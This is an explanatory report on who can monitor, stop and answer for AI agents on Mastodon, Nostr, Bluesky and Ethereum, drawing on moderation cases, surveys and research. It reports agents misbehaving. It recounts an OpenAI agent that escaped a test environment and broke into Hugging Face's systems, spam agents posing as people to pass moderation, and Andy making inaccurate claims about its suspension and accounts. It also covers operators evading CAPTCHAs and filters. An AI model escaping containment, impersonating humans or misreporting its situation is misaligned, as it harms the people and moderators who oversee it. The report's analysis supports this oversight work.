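# Accountability for AI agents on federated networks, peer-to-peer systems and blockchains

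## What are these agents, and what does it mean to hold someone accountable for them?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through accounts, tools or payments. Agents now post on social networks that no single company owns, hold cryptocurrency, and run on computers that belong to many people. Accountability for them depends on who can see what an agent is doing, who can stop it, and who has to answer when it harms someone. One company handles most of this on a conventional platform, but on federated networks, peer-to-peer systems and blockchains, these responsibilities are split among several parties who may not know each other, and sometimes nobody takes them on.

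### Agents and older bots

Automated accounts existed long before AI agents. A traditional bot follows a script, such as one that fetches the weather forecast and posts it every morning at eight. Anyone who reads the script knows what the bot will do. In an agent, a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) picks the next step while the program is running. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) identifies this as the difference, because the model determines which actions occur, in what order, and how many. An agent told to find readers for a weather account might post forecasts, but it might also message strangers, open more accounts or buy advertising. Its operator, the person or organisation that launches it and, where possible, directs it, may not have foreseen any of these other actions.

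There is no agreed, exact definition of an AI agent. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes, acknowledges this and instead lists common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over several steps. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, more strictly requires a language model that keeps a memory between interactions, makes multi-step plans, uses outside tools and can act without human approval of each step, which excludes a plain chatbot.

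Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, instead treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more directly it acts in the world towards long-term goals and the less human direction it receives. This fits practice better, since one operator may approve every post while another leaves the same software alone for a month. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) adds that autonomy is a design decision, which matters for accountability because somebody chose how much autonomy the agent has.

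A typical agent has two parts in different places. The model usually runs on the computers of a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The program around it holds the agent's instructions, memory and passwords, and calls the model over the internet whenever it needs a decision. The operator chooses where to run this program, perhaps on a laptop or a rented server. An agent can also start other agents to do part of its work. Stopping the first one may leave the others running, and Chan and colleagues warned that no method existed for telling when an agent had created others.

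### How a message or a payment travels

A federated network consists of many independently run servers that exchange messages by a shared protocol, a published set of rules for formatting and sending data. Email is a familiar example, since a Gmail user can write to an Outlook user without joining Outlook. The makers of Mastodon, the best-known federated social software, use this example to explain how their software works. On X or Facebook, by contrast, one company owns the servers that hold every account and post.

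Mastodon servers exchange posts through ActivityPub, a protocol that the web standards body W3C (2018) adopted as a formal recommendation in January 2018. The servers that federate through ActivityPub make up the fediverse, and each has its own rules and moderators. The official directory listed about 8,700 Mastodon servers in May 2025 (Oshinowo, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols*).

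Suppose an agent with an account on server A writes to Ben, whose account is on server B. W3C's *ActivityPub* specification gives every user an inbox and an outbox, which are addresses on the user's home server. The agent puts its message in its outbox on A. Server A looks up the address of Ben's inbox and delivers the message to B, which stores a copy for Ben to read. The moderators of either server can now act. B's moderators can refuse all exchange with A, which is called defederation, but neither they nor anyone else can expel A from the fediverse.

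Bluesky, a social network with a look much like Twitter's, runs on the AT Protocol, which separates jobs that a Mastodon server bundles together. An agent's post first goes to the server that hosts its account. A relay collects new posts from many such hosts into one stream. An app reads the stream and builds the feeds that people see. Alongside these, services called labelers attach labels such as "spam" to accounts or posts, and apps use the labels to warn readers or hide the material. Closing the account, dropping it from the stream, hiding it in an app and labelling it are therefore separate decisions, and a different party can take each one. (The company behind Bluesky still hosts most of the accounts and runs the largest app, so the separation is greater on paper than in use.)

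In a peer-to-peer network, users deal with one another without a home server that owns their accounts. The main example here is Nostr, short for "Notes and Other Stuff Transmitted by Relays", although it does use servers, which it calls relays. A user's app generates a private key, which is a secret number for signing messages, and a matching public key, which serves as the account's name. An agent signs its post with the private key and sends it to several relays, and anyone can check the signature. As Oshinowo and colleagues describe it, Nostr relays do not exchange messages with each other the way fediverse servers do; each reader's app connects to several relays and assembles the feed itself. No administrator can reset a lost key or take a key away.

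A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. To make a payment on Ethereum, the largest blockchain for programs as well as payments, an agent writes a transaction, signs it with its private key and broadcasts it. The transaction waits in public view until a validator includes it in a block. Validators are computer operators who put down a deposit in Ethereum's currency and help decide which transactions enter the ledger. The protocol selects one validator at a time to propose a block, and others vote on it. If the payment goes to a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, every computer that keeps a copy of the ledger runs the program and gets the same result.

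Mistakes on a blockchain are costly. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, contrasts a blockchain payment with a request to an ordinary web service, where the provider can cancel a stolen password and a wrong answer does little harm. With a blockchain payment, whoever holds the private key controls the money, and no one can reverse a transaction once it is final. Other traders can also see waiting transactions and place their own orders ahead of them.

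Two further technologies concern where the agent runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter, so an agent inside one could keep a private key secret even from that owner. A decentralised compute market lets many hardware owners rent out processing time, often for cryptocurrency, so an agent does not have to depend on one cloud company.

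### Seeing, stopping and answering

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a paper about the institutions of the European Union, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars of technology have since borrowed this definition. Under this definition, openness alone is not accountability, since information can be public without anyone having to defend it. Consequences must be possible, but the forum does not have to impose them.

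His actors are ministers and agencies, whose names and addresses everyone knows. A forum dealing with an agent on an open network can't start from a known name and address, so it helps to look separately at each power the forum needs.

Monitoring an agent means seeing what it does and knowing who runs it, and a party can easily have the first without the second. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this gap with a 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and had logs of what the agent did, but nothing in the attack traffic gave it a standard way to identify OpenAI. OpenAI had the agent's account and separately noticed odd activity in its own evaluation. The attack was attributed to OpenAI only when the two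 investigations were connected.

Restricting an agent means limiting or stopping it. A defender can do this without knowing whose agent it is, as the Hugging Face case shows. Conversely, Chan and colleagues caution that people who are harmed may thoroughly understand an agent's activities and still be unable to intervene.

Answering for harm means explaining it, repairing it or paying for it, which comes closest to what Bovens meant. Software can produce an explanation on request, but a person or an organisation has to bear the consequences. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar division and lists three things shared technical systems should do for agents: attribute their actions to someone, shape their interactions, and detect and remedy harm.

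A central platform has most of this in one place. Its owner runs the server, the app and the moderation, so staff can read the logs and suspend an account across the whole service. They usually also have the user's email address, phone number or payment card details. Even if those details are false, the company has offices and lawyers, and a court can order it to hand over records. Whether it is also liable for harm caused by a user's agent is a separate legal question. Staff may still fail to notice an agent that imitates a person, and they can see only what happens on their own service.

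Even when every log is open to inspection, two older problems make it hard to hold someone accountable. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a machine learns, its makers and operators may no longer be able to predict its behaviour, and then cannot fairly bear moral responsibility or liability for it. Society would have to give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. The second is the problem of many hands, which Thompson (1980) described in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*: so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Nissenbaum (1996) applied this to computing, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) extends it to machine learning, where one group gathers the data, another trains the model,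 and a third builds a product on it.

Neither problem rules out holding someone accountable. Cooper and colleagues think people can meet the technical challenge of tracing a harm through many contributors. They also note that a society can designate someone as accountable who is not directly to blame, because that party has the money or is best placed to explain. Participants in a workshop described in *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) favoured a similar approach, in which the law would fix in advance who is responsible for each stage of an agent's life. So someone can be liable even if nobody is directly to blame. But all of this assumes that someone can identify the contributors, and on a network of pseudonymous keys even the first of them may be unknown.

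### One agent in three places

In an invented example, Ines, a hobby investor, runs an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets and trades with a small sum of her money. One night, while she is asleep, the agent misreads a rumour, announces on Mastodon and Nostr that a small exchange has gone bankrupt, and sells that exchange's token on Ethereum, none of which she intended.

On Mastodon, the exchange can complain to the moderators of the agent's home server, who can see the account's email address and login records and can impose sanctions of varying severity. According to Mastodon's documentation, limiting an account hides it from everyone on that server except its followers, while suspending it effectively deletes it. A limit does not apply on other servers, whose moderators must decide for themselves.

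On Nostr, the agent sent the same claim to five relays. The exchange has to contact each relay's operator separately, and if four delete the post, the fifth still supplies it. The agent can also send the claim to a sixth relay later. Ines never registered anywhere, so the key identifies her only if she has linked it to herself, for instance by using the same name on Mastodon.

The trades on Ethereum are the easiest to watch and the hardest to undo. Anyone can follow them by address, but the address has no name attached. A validator who refuses the agent's transactions only delays them, since the next validator can include them. Some tokens have an issuer who can freeze them, if the token's smart contract allows it.

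| Where the agent acts | Who can see | Who can stop it there | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central platform, for comparison | The company: posts, logins, contact details | The company | The registered user; possibly the company |
| Mastodon | Readers: public posts. Home server: also email address and logins | Home server, by suspension; other servers, only for their own users | Ines, if her details are real; possibly the server's administrator |
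| Nostr | Readers and relays: signed posts, no registered name | Each relay or app for itself; nobody for the whole network | Ines, if someone can link the key to her |
| Ethereum | Everyone: address and trades, no name | Whoever holds the key; validators only if nearly all refuse; some token issuers | Ines, if someone can link the address to her |

Ines has the most direct control in all three places. Once she wakes up, she can switch the program off, which stops both the posting and the trading. Two companies outside the networks could also intervene. The model vendor can close her account, and the firm that rents her the server can shut it down, although neither is likely to know what the agent has been saying or selling until somebody tells them. Ines could do without both companies by running a downloadable model on her own hardware, a possibility that Chan and colleagues raised in 2024.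 Even Ines could not switch the agent off if it were a sovereign agent, one that holds its own keys and that no single party can shut down.

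## What can a Mastodon server do about an AI agent?

A Mastodon server's moderators have a great deal of power over an agent whose account is on that server. If the account is on another server, they can change only their own server's copy of the agent's profile and posts, according to Mastodon's documentation for administrators. The agent's operator therefore decides which moderators have the most power over it by choosing where to open its account.

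### An account on the moderators' own server

Administrators decide who may join. Spencer-Smith and Tomaz (2025), in *Labour pains*, describe servers that accept anyone, servers where a moderator approves each application, and servers that admit new members only by invitation. Some start out open and close registration when their moderators or machines reach their limit. Approval lets moderators question an operator before the agent has posted anything, though a refusal keeps the agent off only that server. Servers with open registration have to rely on technical hurdles. Newcomers must confirm an email address, the software limits sign-ups from any one internet address, and administrators can add a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software. Mastodon concedes that dedicated spammers get past the basic checks. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports fediverse moderators, reports in *“Boom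 Protocol” Spam* (2026) that whoever was behind a wave of mass sign-ups in September 2026 quickly overcame each new countermeasure.

An account holder can set the bot flag, a checkbox in the profile settings that marks the account as automated. The flag shows readers that they are dealing with software, so they can avoid it. It does not identify the operator or distinguish a weather script from an agent that chooses its own next step. Moderators can make the flag compulsory, but they still depend on operators to be honest.

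After that, moderators mostly learn about trouble from users' reports, and a report does nothing to the agent until a moderator acts on it. On mastodon.social, the original server, people handle every report without automation, according to Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals*. *Single Instance view* (2026), a directory page on mastodon.help, lists about 269,000 monthly active users for the server in August 2026.

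Freezing an agent's account comes closest to pausing the agent. It can't use the account, but its posts stay where they are, and moderators can reverse the decision at any time. Limiting is milder. The agent can still post to its followers, but if it tries to follow someone on the server who doesn't already follow it, that person must first approve the request. Moderators can reverse a suspension within 30 days, after which the server deletes the account's data, but a reinstated account may have lost its connections to other servers. Mastodon emails the account holder about such decisions, and the holder can appeal once within 20 days.

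A suspended user can still view the server's posts unless the administrator changes a setting, so suspension does little to stop an agent whose purpose is to collect data. It also doesn't shut down the program or affect any accounts the agent has elsewhere.

### The suspension of Andy

Andy, an openly declared AI agent that runs on Anthropic's model Claude, reported in *What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account* that mastodon.social suspended it in March 2026. Andy said that it had set the bot flag and that the moderators' stated reason was "mastodon.social does not host generative AI accounts." The posts they cited included one in which Andy had told another user that it keeps memory files between sessions and takes direction from an operator.

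Mastodon's *Community Standards*, which apply to mastodon.social and its sister server mastodon.online, require users to disclose AI-generated content and prohibit accounts that "primarily or exclusively post AI-generated content." The ban applies even when the content is disclosed, so Andy's openness makes no difference. It depends on what an account posts, not on how much freedom the software has, so it covers a person who posts only AI-generated pictures but not a scripted weather bot.

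An operator could easily miss the ban. The six short rules on the server's About page, as mastodon.help copied them in August 2026, require disclosure of generative AI but don't include the ban. It is in the longer standards that the page links to.

Two of Andy's other claims are less well supported. It wrote that there was no appeal. Mastodon's current policy allows an appeal against any decision, heard by a moderator who did not make it, and then a second appeal to the head of moderation. That policy page may be newer than the case, but Mastodon's software has offered an appeal form since version 3.5.0, released well before March 2026. Perhaps Andy never used it. The agent also wrote that it still had accounts on seven other servers and that most of them were happy to have it. Its own list contains only one working account, on the Welsh server toot.wales. CAPTCHAs had stopped three sign-ups,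 more than any policy on AI had, and three more accounts had login problems.

The moderators saw the agent and removed it without needing an explanation from anyone. Nothing in Andy's account suggests that they contacted the agent's operator.

Andy had posted on toot.wales with "no questions asked", but the server did not remain welcoming to agents in general. On 7 September 2026 the administrator jaz (2026) complained about an unnamed agent that was contesting its suspension. The agent had gone through the activities the server's policy prohibited, such as mirroring content and automated hashtag posting, and argued that it had done none of them. It had also emailed the server's help line. The policy was written with scripts in mind and prohibited things that scripts do, which left the agent room to dispute its suspension.

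Nine days later jaz (2026) announced that agents would now owe $100 per account and $10 per email, and would have to name a human owner. The fee was partly a joke, but the owner requirement was a real attempt to find someone who could answer for the agents. An agent called Arkady, which had signed up before reading the policy, replied that it could not meet these terms and asked for its account to be deleted. The server got rid of Arkady without learning who had launched it.

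### What other servers' rules allow

Most servers had no rule on automated tools when researchers last counted. Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026), in *Federating Governance*, collected 28,910 rules from 6,660 Mastodon servers in August 2024 and sorted them by topic using a language model that was 76% accurate on a test set. Automated tools made up 2.24% of the topics, against 18% for hate speech. At a little over four rules per server, that is very roughly one rule on automation for every ten servers. The count predates the agents of 2026, and Muralidharan and colleagues found that rules change slowly. Of 60 servers whose older rules they could recover, 19% changed them between 2022 and 2023 and 10% in the following year.

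A common rule is also unlikely to come from the Mastodon organisation. In *announcing new terms of service for our servers* (2026), it said it had no wish to dictate rules to servers it does not run.

Servers that do have a rule differ widely. Astral.Camp bans AI-generated text and images from posts. Hachyderm's *Bot and Post Automation* sets detailed conditions under which bots are welcome. The research server datasci.social changed its position in less than nine months. In *Clarifying the spam rule* (2025), published that December, its administrators thought automated posts could be fine if used sparingly. By 30 August 2026, attempted sign-ups by AI bots had risen by more than 1,000% within weeks, and Szell (2026), who helps run the server, announced a new rule allowing only human users, but added that the bots wouldn't care.

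| Server | Position | Conditions or sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| mastodon.social | Bans accounts that mostly post AI-generated content | Other accounts must disclose AI content |
| Astral.Camp | Bans AI-generated text and images | Warning or removal of the post, then a temporary or permanent ban |
| datasci.social, December 2025 | Allowed automated accounts | Permission, bot flag, at most one post a day |
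| datasci.social, since August 2026 | Bans all non-human users | None stated |
| Hachyderm | Allows bots | Verification with the server, bot flag, usually a hashtag, at most five automated posts a day |
| toot.wales, since September 2026 | Allows agents on terms | Named human owner, $100 per account, $10 per email |

Hachyderm's conditions are probably the most useful model for a server that wants to admit agents, because most of them concern conduct that moderators can check, such as how often an account posts. A bot on Hachyderm may reply only to a post that tags it, and it may not keep answering every later reply in the thread just because the software carries the tag forward. An agent told to find readers would break this rule the first time it messaged a stranger who hadn't tagged it. A ban on AI-generated text is harder to apply, since moderators would have to know whether a person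 or an AI wrote the text.

### An account on another server

If the moderators of the agent's home server tolerate it but those of server B do not, B's moderators can limit or suspend the agent's account as it appears on B. Suspension makes the agent unfollow everyone on B and removes its posts from B. It does not affect the agent's account on its home server or its followers on other servers.

If many bad accounts come from one server, B's administrators can act against the whole server. The mildest option is to reject its images and other files. They can also limit all its accounts at once, or suspend the server, which is full defederation. After a suspension, B stores nothing from that server except usernames, and all follow relationships between the two servers end. Lifting the suspension later does not restore them.

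Defederation is a clumsy response to a single agent on a general server, because it also cuts off everyone else there. One moderator interviewed for *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) would suspend an individual for serious misconduct but leave the server alone unless it was clearly at fault. Two others wanted to block mastodon.social for what they considered poor moderation, but that would have cut their members off from a huge number of people.

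The balance of power changes if the agent's operator also runs the server. According to its hosts, an agent called Andy, apparently the same one, had been running since March 2026 on kept.live, a small service built for agents. In *The Fediverse for Autonomous AI Agents*, kept.live offered 50 places to other agents, with no CAPTCHAs and no rules against bots. Each agent would get an account on a server running GoToSocial, a lightweight program that exchanges posts with Mastodon, a Bluesky account and access to a Nostr relay. All three services ran on a single virtual server.

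When the person who launched an agent also runs its server, complaints about the agent go to that person, who can ignore them. Other servers can still block the account or defederate from the whole server. Defederation does little harm to bystanders if the server hosts only agents, because it has no human members to cut off. mastodon.social already blocks dozens of servers for the publicly listed reason "Third-party bots", many with names such as "birdsite" that suggest software for copying Twitter accounts into the fediverse.

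But a blocked server keeps running, as a case in November 2026 showed. The FBI seized the domain of a server that ran Mastodon software and hosted explicit, potentially illegal content. IFTAS's *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026) described it as an isolated site to which the rest of the network had already responded. Moderators elsewhere could protect their own users from the site, but removing its address took a government with power over the domain name. The case did not involve an agent. For a server like kept.live, the firm that supplies the machine and the registry that handles the domain name hold the comparable outside powers. Most harm that an agent does in its posts would be far too minor to involve the FBI.

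### Blocklists that servers share

Checking thousands of servers one by one is too much work for volunteers, so they share blocklists. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users and found that 364 of them, about a fifth, published the servers they blocked. Only 169 gave reasons. In 2025, 47.3% of those 169 were already blocking servers because of bots, compared with 50.3% for harassment and 69.8% for spam.

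Some people and groups compile these blocking decisions into lists for others to use. Seirdy Tier-0, which a single person curates, includes a server once at least 15 of 27 source lists block it. CARIAD, which IFTAS maintains, requires agreement among 51% of its sources and a manual check. FediNuke includes only the most severe cases. An administrator can import such a list and untick any entry before applying it, or use a tool such as FediCheck to update the blocks automatically. Each administrator still formally decides, but one who switches on automatic updates has in practice handed most of the decision to the compilers, who often keep their sources private.

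A consensus list is also slow by design. Fifteen of the 27 sources would have to block a new agent server before it qualified for Tier-0, and the count would restart at zero if the operator moved to a new domain name.

The researchers also interviewed eleven moderators and one experienced writer on the fediverse, who disagreed about how much over-blocking matters. One thought a mistaken block caused at most a temporary loss of contact, which was far better than exposing members to harassment. Another refused to use "someone else's moral judgment" against an entire community. A third feared that hostile groups would exploit the lists, as they already use mass reporting to get queer users banned elsewhere. One interviewee thought CARIAD did little to protect Black, Asian and trans communities because it began with the blocks of the most-used servers. Several wanted a record of who had blocked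 a server, when, and on what evidence.

That last complaint matters a good deal for agents. If an entry reads only "bots", the operator of a well-behaved agent that was flagged has no specific claim to rebut, and a moderator elsewhere can't tell whether the agent was posting train times or harassing people.

### What blocking does to the network

Blocking between servers has not split the fediverse into disconnected parts. In *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion*, Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues (2026) combined a snapshot of who follows whom across 5,413 servers with daily records of blocks from August 2023 to July 2024. They counted about 45,000 block actions a day. On average, 98.6% of pairs of servers had the same relationship from one day to the next, and the share of links that were blocks fell from about 16% to 10%. This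 stability is partly due to the method, which held the follow links fixed all year, but the pattern of blocks was also steady over a few weeks at a time.

About 932 servers issued blocks, and about 4,848, or roughly nine in ten of the servers in the data, received at least one. Being on a blocklist is therefore normal, and many servers would have to block an agent's server before it made much difference.

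To estimate the effect of heavier blocking, Arregui-García and colleagues simulated how a piece of news would spread. They divided the servers into those that issue blocks and those that mostly receive them. Within each group, any server with the news could pass it to its contacts. Between the groups, a server took up the news only when a large enough share of its contacts already had it. When spread within the groups was as easy as possible, news that began among the blocking servers reached about 96% of them, and news that began among the blocked servers reached about 80% of the blocked servers. As they raised the threshold for crossing between groups, news stopped crossing from blocked to blocking servers before it stopped crossing the other way. Restoring the blocked links increased the spread, but crossing stayed difficult because of who followed whom.

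Based on these results, a widely blocked agent would lose most of its access to the better-moderated servers but keep an audience among other blocked ones. The results call for some caution because the researchers chose the simulation's crossing rule themselves, and that rule builds in part of the barrier. Arregui-García and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of real blocks, in which activity on defederated servers fell but the posts did not become noticeably less toxic. The fall in activity may not carry over to agents, because people may lose interest when they lose their audience, while an agent on a timer can keep posting at the same rate.

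### Should each server decide for itself?

The best argument for leaving the matter to each server is that people on these networks want different things, often for good reasons. Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, interviewed 20 people, twelve of them Mastodon users, between June and August 2026 about seven uses of generative AI, such as writing a post from bullet points, correcting grammar and summarising a feed. Hardly anyone was simply for or against AI. One participant was happy for it to shorten an announcement but not a heartfelt post. Another started from "AI bad!" but the examples changed their mind about some uses. Participants cared about whether people disclosed the AI, whether users could turn it off, and whether humans were still talking to each other.

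In every scenario, a person was using AI as a tool or reading a feed that AI had arranged, so the study did not test reactions to an agent with its own account. Still, someone who wanted human conversation would object to Andy however clearly it labelled itself, while someone who cared mainly about disclosure might accept it. Because each server sets its own rules, the first person can join datasci.social and the second can join Hachyderm.

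Defenders of the patchwork can also cite Gab, a network known for far-right and white supremacist content that joined the fediverse in 2019. Many major servers defederated from it without any central order, which Spencer-Smith and Tomaz describe as effective self-regulation. Gab's users could still post, but no other server had to carry their posts. In August 2026, mastodon.social still listed gab.com as suspended.

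Gab was easy to block, though, because it was one famous domain that made no effort to hide. An agent is more likely to be one account among thousands, and after a suspension it can move to another server. Andy had already signed up on about a dozen. The new server's moderators would not find the agent's history on a blocklist, because these lists name servers, not individual accounts. Mastodon.social would not normally tell them either, since its policy is to share an account's moderation history only with the account holder.

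Moderators already warn each other about accounts in private groups and under the hashtag #FediBlock, and mastodon.social reserves the right to act against an account with a pattern of harmful behaviour elsewhere, even before it has broken a local rule. A full public register of suspended accounts would repeat the faults of the server lists, with thin evidence and hostile reporting now attached to individuals, most of them human. These are good reasons not to build a register for everyone, but they are weaker against a record that covers only declared agents and their operators, because an operator has much less claim to privacy about a bot's conduct than a person has about their own. Even that record would miss an agent that came back under a new name with the bot flag switched off.

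## Can volunteer moderators find agents that pose as people?

An agent with its bot flag switched off looks like any other newcomer. On a server that approves each application, a volunteer has to judge from a few sentences of text whether the applicant is a person. In 2025 Kyle Kingsbury, who helps run the Mastodon server woof.group for about six hundred queer members of the leather community, described how this can go wrong.

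Woof.group asks applicants for a sentence or two about themselves and their connection to the community. For almost six years this kept out all but a handful of spammers. Then a user called mrfr sent in a good answer that used full sentences, named specific interests and mentioned consent. Kingsbury thought it sounded slightly like a language model but approved it, because some applications from real people sound that way too. A few hours later the account posted an advertisement for a company called Market Research Future, with a link to its site.

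Accounts with the same name had applied to other servers, using a different text for each. From these texts, Kingsbury suspected that the company or a subcontractor was running a program that used a language model to assess a server, write a suitable application and then post advertisements. Kingsbury telephoned the company but had not heard back at the time of writing. If this is right, mrfr was closer to an agent than to a script, although a program that always follows the same three steps makes few choices of its own.

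Moderators on different servers soon connected the accounts because they all had the same name and linked to the same site. A more careful operator would avoid that mistake, and Kingsbury saw no reliable way to refuse such applications without also refusing people. Moderators can clean up after a wrong approval, but a wrong refusal can deprive somebody of the only community of its kind they have found. Demanding proof of identity would shut out people who are closeted, isolated or living under a repressive government, who may need the server most. Kingsbury guessed that forums like woof.group had perhaps five or ten years left, and expected spambots to start contesting moderation decisions by email, much as the agent suspended from toot.wales later did.

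### The Boom Protocol wave

By late summer 2026, moderators also had to deal with more attempted sign-ups. The rise of more than 1,000% that led datasci.social to admit only humans means there were at least eleven times as many as before. Szell gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could have been ten a week or a thousand. He also didn't explain how the administrators knew that the applicants were AI bots. The humans-only rule doesn't help moderators find agents, but it gives them a simple ground for removing any they do find.

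The Boom Protocol wave followed within two weeks. It is named after "BoomProtocolProbe", a term that administrators connected with a mass of new accounts. The administrator of hear-me.social noticed a pattern in the usernames and set Mastodon to hold every matching name for approval. After rejecting dozens by hand, the administrator added a rule at Cloudflare, which filters traffic before it reaches a website. The rule blocked 59 attempts in about eight hours on 10 September. IFTAS, which began collecting advice on the wave the next day, gave no total for the whole network, so this server's count is the best guide to the wave's scale.

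Administrators came up with other defences, including one server's database rule for Mastodon and for PeerTube, a federated video program. People testing Fediponics, a new filtering service, could automatically suspend the accounts by keyword. Whoever was behind the attack changed approach several times within days to get past these defences, and IFTAS suspected they were reading administrators' posts about countermeasures. IFTAS asked administrators to share details only in private groups, by email or through other back channels. The administrator of bardicperspiration.club was already doing this. On 10 September, they had announced a working fix that took two minutes to apply and offered it to anyone who asked by message.

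Secrecy probably gained some time, but on a network of thousands of independent servers, someone who runs a small server alone and belongs to no private group will hear about the fix late, if at all. The staff of a central platform don't face this tradeoff, because they can change a filter for every user without telling anyone.

Servers that already required approval for new members had an easier time. A moderator of the server The Wandering Shop, who posts as Managing Barista and Janitor (2026), wrote on 14 September that other servers were suffering from sign-up spam but theirs was not, because new members had to "knock first". But Spiegel (2026), in *購読スパムとかフォローだけスパムとか*, a Japanese blog post about sign-up and follower spam, writes that spam applications pile up in the approval queue and bury the real ones. People who would have made good members may then wait a long time for an answer.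 Spiegel, who runs a personal server, avoids the problem by accepting no registrations.

By 24 September, Mastodon's engineers were publicly describing an "ongoing wave of subscription spam" across the fediverse. They warned that a fix would probably require deep changes to the sign-up process and might stop people from registering through existing apps. Such changes would also make it harder for real newcomers to join.

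### Who ran it, and was it an agent?

Nobody has publicly identified the operator or established that one person was responsible, though the administrator of hear-me.social assumed so in asking "What is wrong with this person?" IFTAS lists the wave on its home page under "GenAI Agentic bulk account creation", but the evidence it has published does not establish that AI agents were responsible. An ordinary script would also produce usernames that follow a pattern and requests that come from a program instead of a browser. The quick changes of approach show that somebody or something was watching the results, but this could have been a person editing a script, perhaps with an AI coding tool, or an agent told to keep trying until it got in. Moderators cannot tell the difference from the outside. On the public evidence, a script with an attentive owner explains the wave at least as well as an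 agent does.

Some people suspected that the sign-up spam came from iLands, a platform on which people create AI agents that then try to earn money online, but nothing published ties iLands to it. In the same week as the spam, Koebler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that iLands agents were emailing journalists, lawyers and academics with unsolicited offers of work. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness, received about 40 such emails in a week. The moderator at The Wandering Shop came across this report while following up the sign-up spam. In its own figures for 23 October, iLands counted 77,508 active agents, of which 5,210 had acted on an outside social network, and the only network listed was X.

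iLands is more useful as a contrast. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found no human orchestration behind the emails, which makes this a clearer case of agents acting for themselves than the Boom Protocol wave, if the company's review is right. It was also easier to do something about. The agents named their platform, the platform had a founder whom people could complain to, and within days the emails carried an unsubscribe link. The administrators who were rejecting Boom Protocol accounts had nobody to write to.

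### Portal Kombat and shared warnings

A server that cannot identify an operator may still recognise the operator's habits if another server has seen them before. IFTAS runs a warning service, the Social Web Information Sharing and Analysis Centre, which collects signs of an attack and passes them on. Its longest test so far is Portal Kombat, a Russian state-sponsored propaganda operation. According to IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026), the centre had tracked Portal Kombat on ActivityPub for more than a year before the operation shifted, in November 2026, to opening accounts with hosts on Bluesky's AT Protocol.

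The accounts publish thousands of copies of the same post, partly to flood language models' training data with pro-Russian material. The operation looks for hosts that have open registration and may be unmonitored. It opens only a handful of accounts a day on any one host, so sign-up rate limits do not catch it.

IFTAS mentions no AI agents here, and the methods it describes do not require any. The usernames and profile texts follow templates, and a simple script can copy posts. This repetition is also why a shared list works against these accounts. The centre publishes a catalogue of the usernames and profile texts, along with a live list of hosts where it suspects there are such accounts, and moderators can check new accounts against both. An agent that wrote a new profile for every account would give moderators much less to compare.

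The results are mixed, even against such a repetitive opponent. The warnings gave moderators something to search for, but the operation continued for over a year and then moved to Bluesky's network. IFTAS does not say why, but the fediverse may have become too difficult, or Bluesky's network may have looked like a better target. IFTAS published its advisory about the move on 5 December, up to five weeks after the move began. At that point it was still trying to reach the affected hosts and had not yet automated its tracking there. A warning also does little to protect a host that its owner has stopped monitoring. IFTAS keeps a blocklist of abandoned and unmanaged fediverse servers, and may extend it to AT Protocol hosts.

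### The people who do the checking

Volunteers do most of this work. IFTAS's 2026 survey of server operators, published on 15 October, covered more than 400 servers that hold about a third of all known fediverse accounts. According to Hof's summary in *Fediverse Report* (2026), the respondents' main problems were automated spam campaigns and AI agents. Among servers with more than ten accounts, 58% had all-volunteer moderation teams. Of the servers that disclosed their finances, 65% lost money every month, and together they took in about €37,000 a month against costs of €85,000.

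In the same survey, 27% of respondents had felt close to burnout over the preceding year, and a further 14% had experienced it. The true figures could be higher or lower, because people who are struggling may be more likely to answer such a survey, or may have no time to. These moderators would have to read several times as many applications, and read them more suspiciously.

The best staffing figures come from the year before. IFTAS's *The 2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Report Is Here* (2026) put the average at one moderator for every 3,500 users, a worse ratio than in the previous survey. Many moderators also have other jobs on the same server. According to IFTAS's *The 2026 Social Web Operations Survey is Open* (2026), 45% of administrators had three or more major responsibilities, such as maintaining the machines, writing the rules and handling reports. One person may therefore have to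 deal with a wave of sign-ups and an urgent software flaw in the same week.

Volunteer moderators can still make a difference. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) cites estimates that AI generates around 5% of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia but as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and gives volunteer moderation as one reason for the gap. Gilbert, who moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer questions about history, describes the new job of keeping such places human as gruelling. The comparison is limited evidence that volunteers help, because the sites differ in many other ways and such estimates leave out AI text that nobody recognised.

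In the 2026 survey, 67% of operators said they wanted tools that would give trusted people from other servers some moderator access, and 60% wanted to hand bot and spam defence to a shared service.

### How accurate is the software?

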